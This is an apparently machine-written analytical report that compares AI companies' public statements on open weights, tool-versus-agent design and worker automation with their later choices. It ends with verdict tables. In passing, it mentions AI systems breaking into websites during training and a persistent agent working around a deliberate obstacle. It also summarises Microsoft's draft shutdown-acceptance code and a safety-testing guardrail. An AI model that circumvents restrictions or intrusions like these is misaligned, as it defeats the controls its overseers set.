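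In private, the founders were already considering limits on openness. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder, that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". By his account, the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and sharing the science was useful in the meantime, partly for recruiting. He was responding to an article which warned that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. Musk answered "Yup". The email predicts OpenAI's later conduct better than the launch post does, but outsiders could not read it until OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued the company.

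OpenAI warned the public in its April 2018 charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and spam. It released a small version at once, two larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and Salesforce had published a slightly larger language model.

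OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2's weights is some of the best evidence that safety concerns can influence a release. OpenAI had no product whose sales the weights would have damaged, and it eventually published them. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and the delay did attract attention. OpenAI was also close to pursuing commercial goals, since it created a profit-making arm in March 2019.

OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for not releasing GPT-3's weights in 2020. It published a detailed paper but sold access to the model through its own service. OpenAI said that the income would pay for research, that most outsiders lacked the hardware to run so large a model, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI withheld even basic technical details, including the model's size, data and training method. Its report cited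 both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

OpenAI *narrowed* its founding statement. It continued to publish research and released some smaller models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, but stopped explaining how it built its most important systems. It *kept* to the charter's forecast that it would publish less. A close reading of the charter in 2018 would have predicted these choices better than the company's name.

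OpenAI's partial return to openness began in early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though not all his colleagues agreed. In March, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* included hints of open models to come, and its introduction raised the possibility that closing its models had harmed OpenAI's business. On 31 March, Altman promised an open-weight language model "in the coming months".

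OpenAI postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models under an Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August 2025, a little over four months after Altman's promise. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5, which it kept closed.

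### Grok, Mistral and two Chinese developers

Musk has promised several times to publish xAI's models. On 11 March 2024, less than two weeks after suing OpenAI, he wrote that xAI would open-source Grok that week. xAI did so on 17 March, publishing Grok-1 under an Apache 2.0 licence.

In February 2025 Musk stated a general rule that xAI would open each model once its successor was fully out. He expected xAI to open Grok 2 within a few months, once Grok 3 was mature. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, under a licence that forbids using them to train other companies' models. Grok 4 had been on sale since July, so under the rule xAI arguably should have opened Grok 3 by then too. Musk instead said xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months. That promise has its own deadline, and the verdict of *narrowed* on his general rule rests only on what had happened by August 2025.

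The French company Mistral has changed direction more often. In September 2023 it presented open models as central to its mission and published its first model under Apache 2.0. In February 2024 it launched its flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a distribution deal with Microsoft. That July it published the weights of Large 2, but only for research and other non-commercial use. It kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then released the weights of Large 3 under Apache 2.0 that December. Lambert noted on 17 October 2026 that Mistral had announced Large 4 but had not yet released its weights. The Next Web reported their release later that month (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

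Someone who used Mistral's founding philosophy to predict whether it would release its flagship model's weights would have been wrong in early 2024 and right at the end of 2025. Mistral has a hosting business, so it gives up less by publishing weights than OpenAI would. But that incentive hardly changed while Mistral's policy went back and forth, so it doesn't explain the changes very well either.

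DeepSeek's policy has held. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company would not go closed. He thought that a strong technical community mattered more, and that keeping a model secret gives only a temporary advantage. DeepSeek's position had improved by January 2025, when its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, but it still published the weights, under an MIT licence that allows others to train their models on R1's answers. In October 2026 Lambert was still comparing Muse Spark Open with a DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so by Zuckerberg's reasoning it had something to lose by publishing the weights.

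Baidu, the Chinese search company, moved from closed to open weights. In April 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that open models would fall further behind, and Baidu kept its Ernie models closed. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next series, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. It published the weights on that date.

### Do companies open their models when they are behind?

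A sceptic could argue that competitive position explains most of this history, and that companies choose principles afterwards to fit what they have done. A company that is behind can't charge much for its model, but giving it away may win users, attract engineers and make it harder for the leader to keep prices high. Once the company is ahead, customers will pay for access, and publishing the weights would reduce its revenue and help rivals catch up.

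In several cases, companies' choices about model weights matched their competitive position. OpenAI closed GPT-3 and GPT-4 when it led the field. Meta opened Llama, xAI opened Grok-1 and Baidu opened Ernie 4.5 when they were trailing. Nolan suggested that Meta's return to open models in August 2026 might also have been an attempt to regain momentum, after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

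About as many cases don't fit the theory. Mistral kept the weights of its flagship closed in February 2024, although OpenAI was ahead. Meta was also behind when it kept Muse Spark's weights closed, and it acknowledged this for coding. Kahn reported that Muse Spark scored 89.5% on one test of scientific reasoning, against 94.3% for Google's best model and nearly 93% for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI was among the leaders when it published the weights of gpt-oss. DeepSeek kept publishing its weights as it caught up, although under the theory it should have become more secretive.

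A narrower version of the theory fits these cases better. A company may be willing to open any model it doesn't need to sell, whether it is ahead of its competitors or behind them. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because customers would pay for GPT-5, and Meta published Muse Spark Open just after launching a better model. xAI mostly releases models it has already replaced. This version also explains why Meta became less open as it moved towards selling model access, even though it was still behind. The Daily Upside suggested that openness makes more business sense for Meta than for its rivals. That also fits, because Meta still earns most of its money from other businesses.

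But a rule that fits a dozen known cases is easy to find after the fact, and DeepSeek is still an exception to this one. A real test would be whether Meta publishes the weights of Muse Wonder while it is still the company's best model. Neither version of the theory predicts that it will, so doing so would be good evidence that Zuckerberg's philosophy influences what Meta does.

European law gives developers another possible motive to release model weights, though a weak one in Meta's case. Kitson linked Meta's release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Constantin explained that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category likely to include frontier models. Meta's commercial restrictions might also have disqualified its model.

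Safety motives are harder to separate from commercial ones, because a company's most profitable model is usually also its most capable, and so potentially its most dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that AI is dangerous enough to need restrictions, while Meta, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia have backed open models, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have a lot to lose from publishing their best models. A company that fears misuse and one that only wants to protect its sales would both keep the strongest model closed and release an older or weaker one. GPT-2 is informative because OpenAI had almost nothing to sell at the time, and few later decisions involved so little commercial interest.

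| Statement and date | What incentives favoured | Later choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: committed to open source AI (July 2024) | Openness at first; closed flagships once it sold access | Closed Muse Spark and Muse Wonder; opened weaker models | Narrowed |
| Meta: careful about what it opens (July 2025) | Freedom to decide later | Some models closed, some open | Untestable |
| Meta: Muse family will include open models (April 2026) | Opening models it did not need to sell | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Kept |
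| Meta: weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (August 2026) | Delay until it had a stronger model | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Kept, late |
| OpenAI: researchers encouraged to publish; patents shared (December 2015) | Openness for recruiting; secrecy once it had products | Withheld GPT-4's technical details | Narrowed |
| OpenAI: will publish less for safety reasons (April 2018) | Little either way at first; secrecy later | Staged GPT-2; closed GPT-3 | Kept |
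| OpenAI: open-weight model within months (March 2025) | A weaker open model beside a closed flagship | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Kept |
| xAI: Grok open within the week (March 2024) | Openness, as it trailed its rivals | Grok-1, six days later | Kept |
| xAI: each model opened once its successor is out (February 2025) | Opening only outdated models | Grok 2.5 in August 2025, with Grok 3 still closed | Narrowed |
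| Mistral: open models central to its mission (September 2023) | Mixed: hosting favours openness, selling access does not | Closed Large in 2024; opened Large 3 and Large 4 | Narrowed |
| DeepSeek: will not go closed (July 2024) | Closing as its models caught up | R1 and later models open | Kept |
| Baidu: open models will fall behind (April 2024) | Closed while it could charge; open after DeepSeek's R1 | Opened Ernie 4.5 | Reversed |
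| Baidu: Ernie 4.5 open from 30 June (February 2025) | Openness | Published on that date | Kept |

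## Tools or agents

Checking whether a company has released the open weights it promised is easier than checking whether its product is a tool or an agent, which depends on how much the software does between one human decision and the next. The distinction between tools and agents began as a proposal for making AI safe, about a decade before ChatGPT.

### The proposal to build only tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue a goal and wanted to make sure the goal was good. Karnofsky thought that even a slight mistake in the goal could be disastrous, and that the institute had overlooked a safer design.

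Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It compares routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ask for another or ignore it. In his description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest. The tool then shows its answer to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Where programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a tool by leaving the action out. He expected such a tool to be "extraordinarily useful" and much safer. He thought it should be the default picture of advanced AI, since nearly all existing software could run that way.

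Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers that reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theories either, so the solution was to prevent them from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the institute, but it doesn't show that developers would refrain from building agents. He also conceded that people might gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data, dropping human review of steps that had proved reliable. Companies later turned assistants into agents in much the same way.

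K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, instead described advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. Agents would be one type of product among many. In two chapter titles, he states that agents with general intelligence "offer no compelling value" and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

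### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and revised since, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a world of tool AIs would not last. The argument combines several premises about economics and intelligence, most of which can now be compared with what happened.

The argument starts from what customers want. People use a map to get somewhere, so they would pay more for a car that drives them there than for excellent directions. Companies now sell AI as something that does tasks for people. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Dev Day 2025* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, speaking at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, described a move from systems that people can ask anything to systems that they can "ask to do anything for you". A sales pitch is weak evidence of demand, but Meta, OpenAI and a start-up called Instinct are now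 competing to sell similar personal agents.

Gwern's next premise is that a person who has to approve each step limits how fast the whole process can go. The reasoning comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up computers. If the person's part takes a share *h* of the original time, and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

If human checking takes up a fraction *h* of the original time, a faster AI can speed up the whole process by at most 1/*h*. The process can become at most twice as fast if checking takes half the time, and at most ten times as fast if it takes a tenth. This limit matters much more in some jobs than in others. A share-trading program cannot wait for someone to read each order, but a person can approve a refund request with one tap, and the delay hardly matters.

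Gwern also expected human checks to become less valuable as AI improved, and eventually to do harm. The essay's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, more and more victories came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But many office tasks lack the fixed rules and undisputed winner of a chess game. When OpenAI launched its personal agents in 2026, its systems were still breaking into websites during training, so human checks were clearly still useful.

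Another premise is that an agent should do at least as well as a tool on any task, and better wherever acting helps. The argument for this is close to a proof, because an agent can always do what a tool does by limiting itself to giving an answer. Gwern added the important condition that the agent must be able to learn when not to act. Much of the disagreement about safety is about whether developers can meet it.

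The premise about intelligence has a more mixed record. Gwern argued that a system learns better if it can choose what data to study, how long to think and which guesses to test. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to predict human players' moves and then became far stronger by playing against itself. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 gained most of their general ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how a tool would learn. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) became central later, with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. But Gwern's later revisions acknowledge being surprised that GPT-3 could imitate an agent quite well after learning only to predict text.

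Gwern concluded that people would systematically prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse. Regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow the change, "but the pressure will always be there". The forecast was correct about the direction, though setting no date made it easier to get right. Gwern gave less attention to the cost of running agents, which delayed a wide release at OpenAI.

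Drexler's model has not failed either. Gwern compared doing a task with and without a person in the middle, while Drexler compared one general agent with many specialised services. A coding agent that a company rents by the month is both an agent and a service. In a talk about his model, *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler called agents "useful products of diverse kinds", which describes the present market fairly well. Whether companies will resist handing over strategic decisions is still open.

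### One model used three ways

Suppose a museum's website charges children the adult price. An employee pastes the ticket page's code into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The model works as a tool when it points to a faulty line and the employee corrects it.

The employee could instead open the same model inside a code editor that lets it read the museum's files. The model writes a corrected line, and the editor shows it next to the old one. The file doesn't change until the employee clicks "accept". This is still a tool, although the employee now does much less of the work.

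Finally, the employee tells the model to find and fix every pricing error on the site, and goes home. The software lets the model edit files, run tests, read the results and try again. If the model also has the password for the live site, it can publish its changes before anyone arrives in the morning. The model is now an agent, with the same weights it had in the chat window.

The software around the model changed, and so did the permissions the employee gave it. In Karnofsky's terms, the model calculates an answer every time, and the surrounding product determines whether anything acts on it. Small settings can matter a lot. If the overnight agent can change only a copy of the website, the employee still decides what visitors see. If the code editor has an "accept all" button, a person who always presses it without reading gives up most of the control the design was supposed to provide.

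*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't make a model docile just by wishing, that training models to be more effective also makes them more driven, and that models increasingly take initiative. Training certainly affects what happens overnight, since a weak model would probably get stuck on the museum's first error and a very persistent one might work around an obstacle the employee put there on purpose. But a model that has no means of changing the website could do so only by finding a way around the restrictions or persuading somebody to help.

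A company can therefore turn a tool into an agent by changing a default setting, without training a new model. A statement that "our AI is a tool" gives customers little protection against this. They would learn more from a list of the actions the product will never take without a person's approval.

### OpenAI: "a tool, not a creature"

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about his worst fear and raised the effect of AI on jobs. Altman replied that it was important to think of GPT-4 "as a tool, not a creature", and that people had a great deal of control over how they used it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He had used the same contrast at a dinner with members of the House of Representatives, Representative Ro Khanna told CNN (2023).

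Altman explained the remark more clearly after the hearing, when a reporter asked how soon AI might become self-aware. He said people should keep calling it a tool "because it's so tempting to anthropomorphize it", Fox News reported. He was mainly warning people not to mistake software for a living thing. His Senate answer does mention control, and out of context it sounds like a promise to keep AI under step-by-step human direction, but it describes GPT-4 as it was then and sets no limit on later products.

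Agents were also already part of the discussion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, warned about the plug-ins that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT. He also mentioned AutoGPT, a program that other developers had built on OpenAI's models and that could access the internet and write code. Altman did not disavow any of this in his remark. At OpenAI's first developer conference that November, he told the audience that people would eventually ask a computer for what they needed and it would do the tasks for them.

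Altman kept calling AI a tool while promising agents, and evidently saw no conflict between the two words. In written evidence to another Senate committee on 8 May 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he predicted that artificial general intelligence would be "the most powerful tool ever created". He also said that OpenAI would release agents that year for "real-world tasks like making doctor's appointments and helping to run a business".

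OpenAI kept the promise about agents, although much of the work was already finished. In January 2025 it had released Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. It launched Codex, an agent for programmers, eight days after the testimony. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which combined browsing with research and could help schedule appointments. In October it made Codex generally available and introduced AgentKit, which lets developers assemble agents from drag-and-drop components, as ETCentric's *OpenAI Debuts Features That Make ChatGPT More Like an OS* describes. Because the promise came so soon before the Codex launch, few of OpenAI's customers would have learned much from it, though it would be useful to a senator who doesn't follow the industry.

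The company went further on 29 September 2026, when it unveiled Dots, personal agents that people can contact by text message or workplace chat. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot works through the applications its user has connected and contacts the user only when something needs review or attention. At the launch, Altman compared using one to delegating work to a "high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

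The launch version was available to subscribers on the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and to some business customers. Altman said the agents needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 Plus plan. It had begun sending easier tasks to cheaper models, and said that one of its newer models cost about a seventh as much as its earlier flagship on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). An outsider could have predicted the timing much better from the price of computing than from anything Altman had said about tools.

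OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants, called Dots, that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and "find ways to help before you ask". Software that helps unasked is more than a tool, but OpenAI still leaves some decisions to people. In one example, a Dot finds that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots also ask before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, and users can add their own rules. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

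These approval rules fit Gwern's exceptions well. Companies keep a person involved where an error would be serious and checking is easy. Law may have mattered too, since OpenAI left out the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland until December, and Forlini suggested that strict privacy rules could be the reason.

Altman's 2023 remark can't be tested as a statement about autonomy, because any agent OpenAI built would have been consistent with it. Dots are harder to reconcile with his warning against treating AI as a creature, because users can name them and choose their shapes, and OpenAI's own examples include a green one that looks like a frog. Still, Altman was advising people how to talk about AI and made no promise about how OpenAI would design it.

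### Microsoft: from copilots to autonomous agents

Microsoft's name for its AI assistant, Copilot, implies that the user is the pilot and remains in charge. When the company announced Copilot for its office software in March 2023, it told users that they would decide what to keep, change or discard. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, contrasted the new assistants with older AI that had run on autopilot. Microsoft stated a more definite philosophy than Altman did, because it described how the software and its user would divide decisions.

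In October 2024 Microsoft announced ten autonomous agents for business tasks such as researching sales leads and dealing with suppliers, and said customers would soon be able to build their own in Copilot Studio. An event such as an incoming email could start one of these agents without an employee typing a request. In May 2025 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, introduced a coding agent that works on assigned tasks in the background and submits its changes for a person to review.

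Microsoft therefore narrowed its copilot philosophy within about nineteen months. It continued to sell assistants that leave decisions to the user, and the GitHub agent kept a person at the last step. But a customer who had expected a person to stay in charge throughout would have been wrong about the autonomous agents. Keeping strictly to the original idea would have left that market to competitors such as Salesforce, which had just launched its own agents. This makes Microsoft's choice one of the few tests of whether a company would give up a market to keep its commitment to tools.

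Microsoft restated the idea in much more detail on 14 September 2026, when it published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the models it develops itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

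The code would not stop Microsoft from selling agents. An agent could work all night and still comply, as long as it kept within its permissions and stopped when told to. The draft also covers only the company's in-house models, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). Many of Microsoft's Copilot products run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer can't assume that the code governs every Microsoft product.

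Microsoft invited comments on the draft code and had not yet used it in training. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027, so there are no later deployment choices to compare it with yet. A good test would come when a customer wants an agent to finish a job that the code requires it to abandon, because Microsoft may lose the sale if its models stop and a competitor's don't.

### Google DeepMind's forecast

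Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg in 2024 that his company was working on systems that could plan and act, and that more "agent like behavior" might arrive that year or the next. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI agents for complex tasks coming* reported that he wanted to combine large models with the company's earlier work on game-playing programs, which "were all agent systems". That October, he again described agents as the stage after chatbots and said they could plan a trip or book tickets, according to Varanasi in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis explains what needs to happen*.

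Google showed its first versions that December. Project Mariner could operate a web browser, and Jules could work on programming tasks. Both began as limited trials, and Google offered them more widely in 2025. Hassabis was right about the kind of product and roughly right about the date, so the verdict is *kept*.

He also told Axios at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that developers would build powerful agents because they would be "economically more useful, scientifically more useful", but that such systems would also be more dangerous in the wrong hands. By May 2026 he was calling the coming year of agents "a little bit like a practice run" for artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*.

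Hassabis's forecast was accurate, but it may not have added much to what an outsider could have worked out from incentives. Gwern had made the economic argument for agents years earlier, and DeepMind had trained agents to play Atari games and Go long before it had a chatbot. The forecast was probably most useful for its timing.

### LawZero and Thinking Machines Lab

A better test would be an organisation that rejected agents and stood to lose by it. LawZero comes closest to meeting the first condition. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the non-profit in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He wanted to build a system he called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own.

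LawZero planned to use this system partly as a guardrail for other developers' agents. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the probability was too high. This is Karnofsky's tool used for a narrower purpose, and LawZero accepted that other people would build agents. The guardrail also partly avoids the speed problem in Gwern's argument, because software does the checking.

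By the end of 2025, LawZero had published research but had released no commercial product or agent. It had kept to its philosophy, but so far it had given up little by doing so, since it had no customers asking for an agent and no shareholders watching a competitor sell one. Researchers still don't know whether a non-agentic system can match the abilities of the best agents, and a donor-funded laboratory can study the question for years without having to sell a product.

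Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, introduced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The start-up said it would build systems that work with people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". Because of the word "solely", the statement is consistent with almost any product, including an autonomous one. Five months later, in July, the company raised about $2 billion.

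Its first product, released that October, was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. A researcher writes the training procedure, and Thinking Machines runs it on its own computers. Tinker gives researchers more control over how a model learns, which arguably fits the company's interest in collaboration. But they can also use it to train agents, and an early group of users at Berkeley experimented with models that use tools over many steps. The founding statement is *untestable*, because neither Tinker nor a fully autonomous agent would have contradicted it.

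| Statement and date | What incentives favoured | Later choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI is "a tool, not a creature" (May 2023) | Reassuring lawmakers; selling agents once they worked | Operator, Codex and ChatGPT agent in 2025; Dots in 2026 | Untestable |
| OpenAI: agents for real-world tasks in 2025 (May 2025) | Agents | Codex, May 2025; ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Kept |
| Microsoft: a copilot, with the user in charge (March 2023) | Assistants at first; agents once competitors sold them | Autonomous agents alongside Copilot from October 2024 | Narrowed |
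| Google DeepMind: agents within a year or two (2024) | Agents | Project Mariner and Jules, from December 2024 | Kept |
| LawZero: AI that is not an agent (June 2025) | Little pressure either way, as donors fund it | Research but no agent by the end of 2025 | Kept |
| Thinking Machines Lab: collaboration, not solely autonomy (February 2025) | Whatever customers would buy | Tinker, October 2025 | Untestable |

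## Augmenting workers or replacing them

Companies use "augment" and "automate" loosely. An agent can finish a task without supervision while the person who used to do it stays employed, and a product can augment a task and still reduce the number of people a firm employs.

### Tasks, jobs and firms

AI *augments* a task if a person still does it with the software's help, and *automates* the task if the person only asks for the result.

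Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the American economy in 2030, sorts a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or creates. Automating one task can augment the whole job. For example, software that writes up a nurse's notes gives the nurse more time for patients. AI automates the whole job only when too little work remains for an employer to pay someone to do it.

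For a *firm*, the question is how many people it needs, which also depends on how much its customers want. Suppose 20 people at a support desk answer 1,000 tickets a day. Their employer buys a product with the slogan "AI that works with your team". At first the product drafts replies, which the employees correct and send. Each ticket takes a fifth less time, so 16 people could now answer all 1,000, even though the product has augmented every task.

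A year later, a manager turns on a setting that lets the product answer simple questions about refunds and passwords by itself, which closes 600 tickets a day. The other 400 are harder, and one person can answer about 40 of them a day, so the desk needs ten people. If quick answers encourage customers to write twice as often, with the same mix of questions, the desk needs 20 people again, though the slogan describes the product equally well at every stage.

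The drafting stage resembles a real case. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents, some of whom had software that suggested replies. Agents with the software resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. If the number of problems had stayed the same, the company would have needed about 13% fewer working hours. Even a tool that makes novices much better at their work therefore gives an employer the option of cutting jobs, though these figures don't show that the company did so.

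### Engelbart and the Turing Trap

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made the classic case for augmentation in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He wanted computers to increase "the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". He imagined an architect at a screen, with a computer "clerk" that did the calculations and redrew the building after each change. His laboratory later developed the computer mouse and an early system of linked documents. Engelbart focused on how to design the machine and said much less about how many architects a firm would employ if they all used it.

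In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson argued that how AI is designed affects wages and power. Alan Turing's test checks whether a machine can imitate a person in conversation, and Brynjolfsson thought AI researchers had become too attached to imitation as a goal. A machine that closely imitates workers can replace them, which weakens their bargaining position. Wealth and political influence then pass to the people who control the machines, and everyone else loses the means to change this. Workers who remain indispensable, by contrast, can demand a share of what the technology produces.

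He also argued that augmentation can create more value, because it lets people do things nobody could do before. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every existing job, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but no antibiotics.

Brynjolfsson thought that existing incentives favoured automation too strongly. Researchers can easily measure a machine against human performance, managers often find it simpler to add a machine to an existing process than to invent a new one, and the United States taxes income from capital less heavily than wages. If he is right, a company that is serious about augmenting workers has to resist selling what many of its customers want to buy.

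Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb objected in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's skill can augment someone else. Satellite navigation, for instance, automated the knowledge of streets that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, and allowed many people without that knowledge to drive for a living. A general promise to "augment workers" is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says which workers it means.

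### Companies that set out to outperform or replace workers

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the mission a little less carefully, as developing AGI.

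A company that hopes to build something better than people at most paid work should expect customers to buy it instead of hiring, even though "outperform" describes what a system can do and an employer might still prefer a person.

OpenAI has also used softer language. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. In January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (Wiggers, 2025, *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*). The phrase makes an agent sound like a new colleague, but an agent that can work all night for very little money could be a serious competitor to human workers.

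The charter's definition was a good guide to the kind of product OpenAI would later sell. It was also informative when OpenAI published it in 2018, because the company then had no commercial product from which outsiders could have inferred its plans. But the charter gave no date, and OpenAI didn't release agents for everyday work until seven years later.

Mechanize, a start-up in San Francisco, stated its aim of replacing workers much more directly. On 17 April 2025 its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), wrote that they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy". They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise using a computer, finishing long projects, working with others and changing priorities when interrupted. They estimated their potential market as total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.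 They expected complete automation to produce enormous abundance. Their first target was software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

The founders later argued, in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), that competition makes full automation inevitable, because systems that can replace people will beat systems that only assist them. Their argument is close to Gwern's about agents and has the same weakness of not giving a date. If the founders are right, a company's promise to augment workers can at most predict what it will sell for the next few years.

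Mechanize sells to AI developers, so its products can help companies that describe their aims quite differently. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Mechanize had been working with Anthropic, which calls its agents collaborators. In August 2026, Google was seeking the start-up's technology and staff in a proposed $1.5 billion deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). A developer can train an agent in a simulated office to finish work unaided and then advertise it as a teammate.

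### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce sells customer-management software and uses its own AI agents to answer customers, so outsiders can compare how it describes the agents with what happened to its own staff. When it introduced the agents as Agentforce in September 2024, it said they would "augment employees".

In July 2025, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, maintained that agents would enhance people, not replace them, Fortune (2025) reported, though he said some jobs would disappear and new ones would emerge. He also said Salesforce had redeployed thousands of employees and largely paused hiring engineers.

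About seven weeks later, Benioff told the Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast, that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". He explained that AI agents had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations and people had handled roughly as many, with nearly identical satisfaction scores (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). The reduction took eight months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. Salesforce had employed more than 76,400 people that January, so the cut was about 44% of the support staff and 5% of the whole workforce.

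Salesforce then gave a gentler account, saying that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases it handled, so it no longer needed to actively fill support roles when people left. It said it had moved "hundreds of employees" into professional services, sales and other work with customers, according to VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). Hundreds of transfers would explain only a small part of a reduction of 4,000. Salesforce didn't say in the statement how many of the others had resigned and how many had lost their jobs. Benioff had earlier put redeployments in the thousands, but that figure covered the whole company.

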